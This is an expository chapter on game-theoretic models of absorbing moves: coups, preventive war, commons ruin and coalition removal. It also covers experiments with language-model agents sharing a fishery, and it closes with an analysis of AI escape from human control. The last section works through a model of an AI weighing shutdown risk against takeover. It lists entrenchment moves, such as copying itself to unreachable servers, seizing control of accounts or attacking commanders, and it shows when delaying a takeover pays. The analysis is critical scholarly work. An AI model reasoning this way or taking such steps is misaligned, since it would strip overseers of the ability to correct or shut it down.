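Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply similar reasoning to coups and revolutions. In their model, a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control of a country, and times are either normal or bad. When the poor are in power, they choose a tax rate, and the rich either accept it or launch a coup. A coup destroys part of that period's income, so it is worthwhile only in bad times, when there is less income to lose.

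The poor would like to prevent a coup by lowering taxes. But they cannot set a tax rate below zero, and one period without taxes may not be enough to satisfy the rich. In that case the poor would have to promise low taxes for several periods, but they will want to raise taxes again once normal times return. The rich foresee this and take power while they can.

When the rich are in power in bad times, they face the threat of a revolution, in which they would lose everything for good. They may respond by giving the poor the vote, which in the model hands over power. Under some conditions, the country alternates between democracy and dictatorship. A revolution is an absorbing move because it rules out further coups, but a coup is not absorbing, since the poor can regain power later.

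Acemoglu and Robinson looked mainly at strategies that depend only on the current situation. Powell also lets the rich punish a broken promise by launching a coup in every later period when times are bad and the poor govern. This threat makes it easier for the poor to keep taxes low, as in an ordinary repeated game. But when the inefficiency condition holds, even this punishment is too weak to prevent a coup.

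In De Figueiredo's model of policy insulation, two parties take turns in office at random. A party gets 1 in each period when only its own policy is in force, 0 when only the other's is, and an amount between 0 and 1, say 0.7, when both are. If each party is in office half the time and both are patient, they can agree never to overturn each other's policies. Each then gets about 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 if they overturn everything.

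Now suppose party A holds office only 20% of the time. Party B can get 0.8 by always overturning A's policy, more than the 0.7 it would get by cooperating. A cannot deter B because A is rarely in office to retaliate.

When A wins office, it can protect its policy so that B cannot overturn it. At δ = 0.9, an unprotected policy that B will overturn at the first chance gives A an average payoff of 0.28. Full protection would raise that payoff to 0.784 if it left the policy's value intact. A will therefore protect its policy even if doing so destroys nearly two thirds of the policy's value.

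De Figueiredo's model implies that parties insulate their policies when one party is fairly sure to lose the next election, whereas earlier writers had expected them to do so when the outcome was most uncertain. Evidence from American states supports the model. Fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when they were politically weak. Democrats were more likely to pass laws imposing procedures on state agencies when they expected to lose control soon. Powell regards these studies as the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism, but adds that they provide little evidence about places with weak institutions, where a bare majority does not bring such clear powers.

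A ruler who fears losing power may also prevent the change that would cause it. Suppose income is 1 a year, and investing 0.2 this year raises next year's income to 1.5. Whoever is in power takes everything, and the ruler has a 60% chance of still being in power next year. Investing then gives the ruler an expected 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.7, and not investing gives 1.6. But if the investment also helps the opposition to organise, and so lowers the ruler's chance of staying in power to 50%, investing gives only 1.55. The ruler then refuses to invest, even though investing would raise total income over the two years from 2 to 2.3. The opposition would gain enough to compensate the ruler, but it can't commit to paying after it takes over.

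### The advantage of striking first

Besides growth, luck and elections, the causes considered so far, power can shift because one side attacks first. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A wins a war with probability 0.6 if it strikes first but only 0.4 if state B does, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.05. Each state can then expect 0.55 from striking first. A peaceful division would have to give each of them at least that much, for a total of 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth.

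In general, no division satisfies both states if

p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂,

where p₁ is A's chance of winning when it strikes first, p₂ is its chance when B does, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of war. This is Fearon's first-strike condition. It has the same form as the earlier example of two players who could both strike, where each wanted 3.75 out of a total of 6.

Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a large and very rapid shift in power. If a state decides not to attack, its rival immediately gets the chance to do so. This leaves no time for the gradual concessions that can prevent a war when power shifts slowly.

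Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that preemptive wars are rare because the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the costs of war. An advantage smaller than those costs still narrows the bargaining range. If each state's cost were 0.1 and the first-strike advantage were 0.15, the range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05, and a small misjudgement could lead to war.

A first-strike advantage also gives states a reason to keep secrets. In February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of defeating Russia if it attacked immediately. Russian leaders, who were almost certain they would win, offered no real concessions. Japan might have got better terms by explaining how it expected to win, but as Fearon notes, revealing its plans could have made the plans less likely to work.

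### Patient countries and the spread of war

In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) combine bargaining with the kind of random changes in strength that Wiseman studied in firms. Their model has any number of countries, and each country's military strength varies at random, with odds that depend on how much it consumes. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them, even though they can bargain and know everything relevant about one another.

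Krainin and Wiseman find that less patient countries can keep peace more easily when all have equal military strength, or when something preserves the existing inequalities. Adding more countries has no consistent effect.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that unequal strength can make peace easier, which seems to conflict with Krainin and Wiseman's result. But Chassang and Padro i Miquel model the fear of an immediate attack, whereas Krainin and Wiseman model an advantage that may later disappear or change hands. An inequality that both sides expect to last could therefore favour peace in both models, while a temporary one would be more dangerous.

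### Experiments on conflict and the future

Tingley directly tested Fearon's formula for preventive war in an experiment where students could reject a split and start a lottery for all future prizes. Given the students' odds and costs, the formula predicts that the declining player will reject every first offer if the chance of another round is above 0.5. Tingley compared chances of 0.3 and 0.7, with 36 students in each group.

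The students played the whole experiment twice. The first time, they rejected almost the same share of all offers at the lower chance (55%) as at the higher one (54%). Offers of at least 0.7 of the prize give the most useful comparison, because they were generous enough, or nearly so, for the theory to predict different responses. As predicted, students rejected fewer of these offers at the lower chance than at the higher one, with rates of 24% and 43% the first time and 35% and 61% the second time.

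At the higher chance, experience with the game seems to have made the students more willing to fight. Tingley looked for further evidence in a university course on game theory, where some students played before a lecture on repeated games and others played after it. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error included no effect and even a small effect in the opposite direction.

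McBride and Skaperdas tested a different reason for fighting. In their model, neither side expects to become weaker, but each has to pay for arms in every period while the other remains a threat, because they can't make a binding agreement to disarm. A war causes destruction once, but it removes the loser, so the winner can stop paying for arms.

They recruited 72 people through a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, and paired them anonymously. Each pair competed for 100 points per round, and each player paid 30 points per round for arms. At the start, each player chose once whether to split the prize or fight. If both chose to split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, 30 points of the first round's prize were lost and a random draw picked the winner. The winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later round, while the loser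 lost 30 points in the first round and earned nothing after that.

In the notation of the permanent grab, R is 20, T is 5 and W is 50, where T and W are averages over winning and losing. The threshold is (20 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 1/3, so players who care only about expected earnings should split the prize if the chance of another round is below 1/3 and fight if it is above.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that stayed at peace |
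|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The large increase from the first row to the other two is highly statistically significant, but the small difference between 0.5 and 0.75 is not. Just over half of the players (39 of 72) chose to fight more often at both 0.5 and 0.75 than when there was only one round. Some players ignored the incentives, since more than a quarter of choices were to fight even with only one round.

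The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise when a longer future makes fighting more profitable. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because the players could not negotiate or offer unequal shares. Even side payments would not have removed the incentive to fight, because an armed peace left the two players only 40 points per round to share, while the winner of a war had 100. In Powell's cases, by contrast, peace yields more in total than war, and the difficulty is dividing that total over time.

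McBride and Skaperdas also assume that a war destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) argues that cooperation becomes more likely if the damage depends on the amount of arms.

### Slow shifts and negotiated endings

Powell's explanation may be weakest in the size of the power shift it requires. With costs of 0.1 on each side, as in the preventive-war example, the explanation works only if a state's chance of winning rises by more than 20 percentage points before the two sides can renegotiate. Powell judged that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war in this way, although he admitted it is hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model.

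States can also resist a shift in power. Powell notes that a state whose resources shrink can spend a larger share of them on arms, so a sudden economic loss may cause a much smaller loss of power. Most of the models assume that one side becomes weak and do not explain why.

Large, rapid shifts are easier to find where a third party can change sides. James Fearon and David Laitin examined 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. They found that changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of a war, and most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself. This shows that power can shift suddenly for outside reasons, although the evidence is about how wars end, not how they begin. Elections and surprise attacks can also produce sudden shifts.

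Leventoğlu and Slantchev raise a different objection, that if a commitment problem causes a war, the explanation should also show how fighting removes the problem. Destroying one side would remove it, but by their count 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory. If two states can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is hard to see why the same problem prevented peace before the war.

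Their own model treats war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Every battle uses up both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse. If only one side attacks, only the other can collapse, so a surprise attack brings a large advantage. Threatening a long war in response does not deter such an attack, because the threat is not credible. Once the attack has happened, both sides would prefer to settle quickly, so the attacker expects a short war.

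As the fighting destroys resources, both sides have less to gain from continuing the war, and threats that would deter a new attack become more credible. At certain points, the two sides can agree on a peace that neither wants to break. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the beginning.

The objection is weaker when the winner removes the loser for good, as in Wiseman's price wars or a successful revolution. It matters most when the victim survives the first attack, because a surprise attack is then not an absorbing move and the threat of a long war works like punishment in an ordinary repeated game. As in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the threat deters an attack only if the victim would want to carry it out.

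## Permanent moves that make cooperation easier

A fisherman who empties a shared lake cannot hope to escape punishment, because the lake stays empty whatever the others decide. A permanent move can therefore support cooperation as well as destroy it, depending on who gains afterward.

### Ruining a shared resource

Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles by the next month, up to that limit. A group of n fishermen can then take 50 tonnes a month between them for ever, or 50/n each. A fisherman who instead takes everything the others leave gets 50 + 50/n tonnes once and nothing afterwards. In the notation of the permanent grab, R is 50/n, T is 50 + 50/n and W is 0, so he holds back if

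δ ≥ n/(n + 1).

The threshold is 0.67 for two fishermen, 0.83 for five and 0.98 for 50. Impatient fishermen empty the lake, and so do fairly patient ones if there are many of them, because each one's share of the future catch shrinks as the group grows, while the amount a single fisherman can grab never falls below 50 tonnes. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) reports a similar result from 2006 by Polasky and colleagues. In a commons whose users can also punish one another, cooperation is possible if δ is large enough and the users are few enough relative to the resource's growth rate.

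Even very patient fishermen may fail to preserve the lake. If one of them expects another to fish it out this month, he loses nothing by taking as many fish as he can, as in the earlier cases of pre-emption.

Under some conditions, the prospect of ruin removes this problem too. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, model a group whose failure to cooperate may cause the environment to collapse, though it can later recover. They find that caring enough about the future can make cooperation each actor's best choice whatever the others do. With many actors, this requires the damage per actor to exceed a fixed level that does not depend on how productive their cooperation is.

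The prospect of ruin may also fail to deter a player who can sell what they destroy. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, describes two players who share a resource that either can liquidate. If both preserve it, each gets an income of r and the game continues. Any liquidation ends the game. If only one player liquidates, that player gets 5g and the other gets g. If both do, each gets 2g.

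If r and g were constant, patient players could preserve the resource, because a permanent income of r is worth r/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5g when δ is close enough to 1. In Seven's main example, however, the income in round t is t and g is e^√t, which eventually grows much faster. In some distant round, liquidating is worth more than all later discounted income and sale proceeds, so neither player would wait beyond that round. Each then wants to liquidate one round before the other, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

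Both players therefore liquidate immediately at every discount factor below 1, and each gets about 5.4. At δ = 0.99, each would get about 128 billion, discounted to the first round, if both waited until round 2,475 to liquidate.

People may also not know how much use a resource can bear. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold.

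When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In other versions, the computer drew the threshold at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had contributed.

The width of the range determines whether the fear of loss is strong enough to make students contribute. Suppose the range is 145 to 155 and the group is about to contribute 155. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 but increases the risk of losing €15 by one tenth, at an expected cost of €1.50. If the range is 140 to 160 and the group is about to contribute 160, holding back a chip increases the risk by only one twentieth, at an expected cost of €0.75, so contributing is no longer in the student's interest. Contributing is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

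The groups behaved much as this calculation predicts. With the range of 145 to 155, four groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With 140 to 160, no group escaped it. Students were also less likely to keep their pledges with the wider range, where 55% contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 80% with the narrower one. Each group played for money only once, so the experiment separates the effect of uncertainty from that of patience.

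### Defection that leads to a poorer game

The threat of a worse future can support cooperation even if a deviation makes the future only somewhat worse. In Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues' *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018), two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2 in a rich state or 1.2 in a poor one. The next round is in the rich state if both players cooperate in this one, and in the poor state if either defects.

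Hilbe and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players without assuming that they are rational. The players follow simple rules based on the current state and the previous round. They tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally one tries a new rule at random. If every round uses the same game, whether rich or poor, the population cooperates little. If defection leads from the rich game to the poor one, the population moves quickly towards full cooperation.

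The successful rule is usually *win-stay, lose-shift*, under which a player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If two players follow this rule and one defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The table compares the deviator's payoffs over these three rounds with those from steady cooperation, ignoring discounting.

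| Game | Steady cooperation | One defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always rich | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Always poor | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Rich until someone defects | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |

In the game that is always rich, the deviator neither gains nor loses, so little keeps the population cooperating. When defection makes the game poorer, the deviator loses 0.8, because it faces retaliation and then has to start cooperating again in the poor state.

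Whether cooperation evolves depends on the direction of the change. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight ways the number of cooperators could determine the next state. With these payoffs, cooperation evolved only in the two where mutual cooperation led to the rich state and mutual defection led to the poor one.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly the benefits fall after a defection. In a four-player version with five states, players cooperated 90% of the time if a single defection immediately brought the lowest benefits. The rate was 77% if the benefits fell gradually with the number of defectors, 68% if the fall was delayed, and 15% if the benefits never fell.

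Most of these changes are reversible. In the two-player game, one round of mutual cooperation restores the rich state, so the main simulations show that a worse future deters defection, but not that the change has to be permanent. In another version, any defection leads with probability q to an absorbing state in which neither player can earn anything. Each round of that version also has a 0.1% chance of ending the game regardless of what the players do.

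Raising q increases cooperation. When q is close to 1, the most successful players even cooperate unconditionally, since the threat of permanent loss makes retaliation unnecessary. But the average payoff is highest when q is small, because players can trigger the permanent penalty by mistake. Each player does the opposite of what it intended once in 1,000 decisions. Without the absorbing state, a pair of steady cooperators could expect to play about 1,000 rounds, but if every defection ended the game, they could expect only about 330.

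The players in these simulations always know which state they are in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. In some games, cooperation is possible only if the players have precise information about the state, but in others they cooperate most when they have none.

### Restraint from fear of being next

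Players who gain from removing a rival also lose someone who could have protected them from each other. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any group that holds more than half of the total power can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors then face the same choice, and this repeats until no one else is removed. Each player's first priority is to survive, and the second is to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

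Suppose players A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. A group needs more than half of the total power, or more than 6, to remove the others, so no player can do this alone but any two can remove the third. If B and C removed A, however, C would hold more than half of the remaining 9 and would remove B. Similarly, if A joined either B or C to remove the third player, A's partner would then remove A. The weaker member of every possible pair therefore refuses to join, and all three survive.

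The strongest player, 5, holds back only because it cannot find a partner. It has nothing to fear from joining a pair, since it would be the last survivor. Promising to spare its partner would not help, because the partner knows that 5 would break the promise. This commitment problem keeps the peace, unlike the earlier ones, which led to war.

The outcome changes if a fourth player with power 10 enters the game. The total power is then 22, so a group needs more than 11 to remove the others. The newcomer cannot do this alone, and nobody can safely ally with it. Even if the players with powers 4 and 5 both helped it remove the player with power 3, the newcomer would hold more than half of the remaining 19 and could remove both allies.

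But the players with powers 3, 4 and 5 have a combined power of 12, enough to remove the newcomer. They can do so safely because this returns them to the original stand-off, in which none of them can find a partner against another. Each also gains a larger share of the total power. The player with power 5, for example, goes from 23% to 42%. The newcomer is the strongest of the four and the only one removed. If its power were 13, it would have more than half of the total and could remove the other three.

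The stand-off also depends on the exact distribution of power. If all three players had a power of 4, any two could safely remove the third, since neither would then have more than half of the remaining 8. A stricter voting rule can also make removal safe. Suppose the powers are again 3, 4 and 5, but a removal requires more than 60% of the total power. The two stronger players together have 75%, so they can still remove the weakest. The player with 5 would then have only 56% of the remaining power, too little to remove the player with 4. The stricter rule therefore makes this removal safe for the two stronger players, even though it looks like a protection for weak ones.

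All of this assumes that the players know one another's power, that removals never fail, and that the players think several steps ahead and care only about who survives in the end. An impatient player with power 4 might join the player with power 5 for a short-term gain, even though it would be removed next.

Most importantly, power stays fixed unless someone is removed, and survivors do not gain the power of those they remove. If the strongest player's power grew from 5 to 8, it could remove both others without help. In Wiseman's markets, where strength keeps changing, a stand-off like this would not last among patient firms unless new firms could enter.

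### Language models that share a resource

Since 2024, researchers have also studied cooperation under the threat of ruin among agents run by large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same model share a lake like the one above. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and then talk. If the stock drops below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. Two other versions replace the lake, one with a pasture and the other with a river. A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months.

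Most of the models available at the time failed badly. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most of the others never succeeded, and several always exhausted the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures largely to poor foresight, since the resource lasted significantly longer when they prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In another test, a selfish newcomer joined a cooperative group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, and the success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

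In GovSim, an agent that empties the lake early loses its own future catch, so W is 0. An agent that preserves the lake shows that it can recognise this and act on it. But its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if a permanent move left it better off than cooperation. An agent that cared only about its total catch would preserve the lake and, for the same reason, would take a lasting advantage if it could.

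The results also depend on how researchers set up the agents. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without letting the agents talk. Agents that tried to predict one another caught 207 units in total, while agents that used the shared situation to work out a division of labour caught 400.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to the original amount, but the pool collapses for good if less than $12 remains. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every $1 the group leaves. In one version, all four are equal. In another, a "king" moves after the others and can take everything left.

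| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, equal agents | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, with a king |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only five runs. The high rates for equal agents do not show that models improved after 2024, because GPT-4o itself succeeded in only about half of its GovSim runs. Borah's game is probably easier, since agents also earn points from what they leave in the pool.

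A king that empties the pool hurts itself along with everyone else, which suggests that the collapses under a king were not seizures of power. If everyone takes $15, the king earns 20 points a round, or 240 over the whole game. If the king takes all $75 that the others leave in the first round, it earns 25 points and then nothing. GPT-4o mini's kings took an average of 96% of what was left, and the pool never survived beyond the first round. The four agents together earned 42 points, compared with 1,032 when they were equal.

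The runs that lasted fit the theory better. In Borah's examples from GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as one would expect from a player that holds back only because of later payoffs. In the final round there were no later payoffs to lose, so 25 points were better than 20. But even these kings did not seize a lasting advantage, since they had their power from the start, the others could not take it away, and the game was about to end.

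Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents change the rules of their game. As in GovSim, five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, but each needs 7 units of fish per round to survive. They can propose laws, written as short computer programs, and a law takes effect if a majority votes for it. Laws can limit catches, redistribute savings or permanently expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and counted a run as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

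When fish were plentiful, the success rate was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the fishery shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents, and the success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

The agents often proposed to expel someone but rarely agreed to it. Before each vote, they saw a preview of what the law would do. Across all versions of the game, the preview showed that someone would be expelled in 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of these passed. Self-interest was part of the reason, since agents in seven of the eight models were less likely to vote for their own proposal if the preview showed that it would expel them rather than someone else.

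The agents do not seem to have been calculating who would be next, although this looks like the restraint in the coalition model. Rehm had them vote on different versions of the same law. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named someone to be expelled at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A voter worried about being next should be wary of a law that might later expel anyone, but the delay made the agents far more willing to accept it.

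The agents had little need to expel anyone when they had a reserve to share. In another test of the harshest version, the group began with 100 units in reserve, more than enough to cover the eventual shortfall of 7 units a round. The success rate rose to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the reserve, and most groups did not distribute it well enough to prevent starvation or collapse.

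## An AI's escape from human control as an absorbing state

The language models in these experiments could ruin a fishery or expel one another, but the researchers could stop the simulation at any moment. An AI that runs something people depend on might be able to prevent them from stopping it. This would be *entrenchment*, which means that an agent gains a position where others can no longer remove, correct or effectively punish it.

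### Players, states and moves

The simplest version has two players, an AI and the people responsible for it. In each period the AI either does its work and accepts correction, or tries to escape control. The people either let it run, or shut it down, retrain it or restrict what it can do. The state is everything that determines whether correction would work, including who holds the passwords and the money, where copies of the AI are running, and whether anyone else can still do its job.

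An AI could make any of the three kinds of absorbing move:

| The AI runs | Disabling punishment | Changing the payoffs | Removing players |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | It copies itself to servers that the owners cannot reach | It rebuilds the firm's systems so that nobody else can run them | It buys out the shareholders who could replace it |
| A benefits agency | It takes sole control of the accounts that can switch it off | The staff who used to do its work leave, so switching it off would stop everyone's payments | It persuades the government to abolish the office that inspects it |
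| An air-defence system | It stops obeying the order to stand down | It replaces the older defences, so switching it off would leave the country exposed | It attacks its commanders |

The payoffs can change without the AI planning it, as when the agency's staff leave because they have nothing to do. People can still switch the AI off, but doing so would hurt them, so their threat is as weak as Colin's threat to cancel Rowena's division at his own expense.

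An AI is a player in the game only if it pursues goals of its own. If it just carries out instructions, the player is whoever gives them, and the AI is one of that player's resources.

An AI's escape from human control is an absorbing state only if humans can never regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A one-week lockout of an AI's operators would not meet that standard.

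An absorbing state can be comfortable for the people in it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. An entrenched AI could provide everyone with a comfortable income, leaving people disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Their payoffs would then depend on the AI's policy, and they could do nothing if that policy changed.

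### Saklakov's model of shutdown and takeover

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reduces an AI's choice between complying and taking over to one calculation. The AI receives a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. While it complies, people shut it down with a fixed probability h each period, and it receives nothing from then on. A takeover always succeeds. It brings no reward in that period and subtracts C from the AI's payoff once, but afterwards the AI receives 1 in every period with no risk of shutdown. Shutdown and the autonomy that follows a takeover are both absorbing states.

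If the AI complies, its reward t periods from now has weight δᵗ and arrives only if the AI has survived t chances of shutdown. Compliance is therefore worth

1/(1 − δ(1 − h)),

and takeover is worth

δ/(1 − δ) − C.

These payoffs are totals, not averages, so C can be measured in periods of reward. In Saklakov's main example, δ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period. Compliance is then worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C, so the AI gains by taking over if C is below 48.75.

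Takeover means accepting a loss now for a later gain, so it attracts only patient players. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per period and takeover brings no additional loss, the AI does better by taking over when its discount factor δ is above about 0.91. At δ = 0.5, it does better by complying, even if takeover brings no additional loss and the risk of shutdown is 50%. A compliant AI facing a 1% risk can expect to run for only 100 periods. Compliance is therefore never worth more than 100, however patient the AI is, while the value of autonomy has no upper limit.

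Saklakov leaves out failed takeovers. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and failure means immediate shutdown. At δ = 0.99, the AI gains by trying if 99p − C is more than 50.25. This requires a p of about 0.51 when C = 0 and about 0.61 when C = 10. The table shows how the required p varies with the AI's patience when C = 0 and the risk of shutdown is 1%.

| δ | Value of compliance | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success required |
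|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | takeover never pays |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 99.0 | 9,999 | 0.01 |

In the earlier example, a grab yielded 4 per period if it succeeded and 1 if it failed, while cooperation yielded 3 per period for ever. Even a very patient player therefore needed at least a 2/3 chance of success to attempt the grab. Here, people will eventually shut down even a compliant AI, so an AI that cares about the distant future has almost nothing to lose by gambling, and the chance of success it needs falls towards zero.

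The figure is 0.51 because the risk of shutdown and the rate at which the AI discounts the future are both set at 1% per period. With a 10% risk of shutdown, a chance of 0.09 would be enough, while with a 0.1% risk the AI would need a chance of 0.92.

### What the AI gains from autonomy

If people never shut the AI down, compliance at δ = 0.99 is worth 100 and takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of the takeover. By taking over, the AI would lose one period's reward and C, and gain nothing. This holds at every discount factor, so in this model takeover can be the better choice only if the AI risks being shut down.

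This is because the AI earns 1 per period whether it is autonomous or supervised. The model therefore represents self-preservation but not ambition. A real AI might want autonomy because its overseers limit its resources or forbid something it is trying to do. Suppose the AI instead earns w per period when autonomous. With no risk of shutdown, takeover is worthwhile if 99w − C exceeds 100, where C is the cost of takeover. So w must exceed about 1.01 if C is 0, and about 1.5 if C is 48.75.

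Lowering the risk of shutdown makes takeover less attractive to the AI. At δ = 0.99, the largest loss the AI would accept in order to take over falls from 48.75 to about 8 when the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. But people want to be able to shut an AI down because it may malfunction or do harm, and the model assigns no value to that ability. The model therefore cannot show how much control people should give up for the sake of peace. The same question arises for proposals to make deals with AIs.

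Saklakov states that almost any reward function would give the AI a reason to take over, citing a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that avoid being switched off. However, an AI that would rather keep running may not find a takeover worthwhile, as the limit of 48.75 shows. The theorem also concerns reward functions drawn at random, whereas developers choose what they train an AI to do.

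### Whether people must strike first

Saklakov then lets people respond by either trusting the AI or pre-empting it with a shutdown, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Both sides do well if people trust an AI that cooperates. If people trust an AI that fights, it takes over and they suffer a catastrophe. If they pre-empt an AI that would have cooperated, they lose its services and it gets a payoff of 0. If they pre-empt an AI that fights, both do badly. Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace unless the AI would lose by taking over. If it would lose nothing, people expect an attack and strike first.

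This conclusion is too strong. If trusting the AI means never shutting it down, the risk of shutdown is zero, so takeover is always worse for the AI than compliance. Trust and cooperation are therefore always an equilibrium in Saklakov's model. The argument works only if people who trust the AI may still shut it down, for example because a newer model replaces it or a new government changes its mind.

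Pre-emption is not a dominant strategy, contrary to Saklakov's claim, because people do better by trusting an AI that will cooperate. If the AI is exactly indifferent between takeover and compliance, it has no reason to abandon cooperation, so peace remains a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one.

Saklakov is right that trust and cooperation are not an equilibrium when takeover is strictly better for the AI than compliance. But open conflict is not an equilibrium either if a losing fight is worse for the AI than a quiet shutdown. In that case, the AI does better by cooperating if it expects people to pre-empt. But if people expect it to cooperate, they would rather trust it. If it expects trust, it would rather fight, and if they expect a fight, they would rather pre-empt. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, so there is some chance that people trust the AI and it cooperates.

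Fear is a more convincing cause of conflict here. An AI at δ = 0.99 that could take over without lowering its own payoff would have a reason to do so once it believed the risk of shutdown was above about 1 in 10,000 per period. If taking over lowered its payoff by 10, the threshold would be about 1 in 800. People who suspect the AI are more likely to shut it down, and the AI knows this, which gives them more reason to suspect it. The armed groups in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model are in a similar position, because each might attack solely out of fear that the other will.

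To break this circle, people would have to know that the AI has no reason to attack. Saklakov argues that checking this may be impractical because it requires finding the best plan for an agent in a complicated world. When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, no known general method finds that plan efficiently in large cases.

### Other assumptions in the model

In Saklakov's model, the AI attempts takeover immediately or never, because its chance of success stays constant. Suppose instead that a free attempt would succeed with probability 0.4 today and 0.9 in 20 periods, with a discount factor of δ = 0.99 and the risk of shutdown still 1% per period. An immediate attempt is then worth 39.6, permanent compliance 50.25, and complying for 20 periods before attempting takeover about 76, so the AI does better to comply now and attempt takeover later.

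The fixed risk of shutdown also removes the main idea of a repeated game, that treatment depends on conduct. If people shut an AI down 1% of the time whatever it has done, it cannot earn their trust. An AI would have a reason to cooperate if a good record lowered its risk of shutdown and it believed the lower risk would last.

Saklakov conjectures that if there are several AIs, a single one with a reason to seize power could draw all the others into conflict. But Bales points out that people might ally with some AIs against others if no AI had a decisive advantage. As in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, such an alliance is safe for the AIs that join it only if they will not be its next targets.

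The calculation also assumes that the AI maximises reward over an unlimited future. Suppose instead that it cares only about a task lasting a fixed number of periods and does not discount within them. With a 1% risk of shutdown, a takeover that is certain to succeed and involves no direct loss is worthwhile only if the task lasts at least 15 periods. With a direct loss of 10, the task must last at least 52. Bales similarly distinguishes narrow goals, such as giving advice on one share purchase within a minute, from broad ones, such as making as much money as possible without limit.

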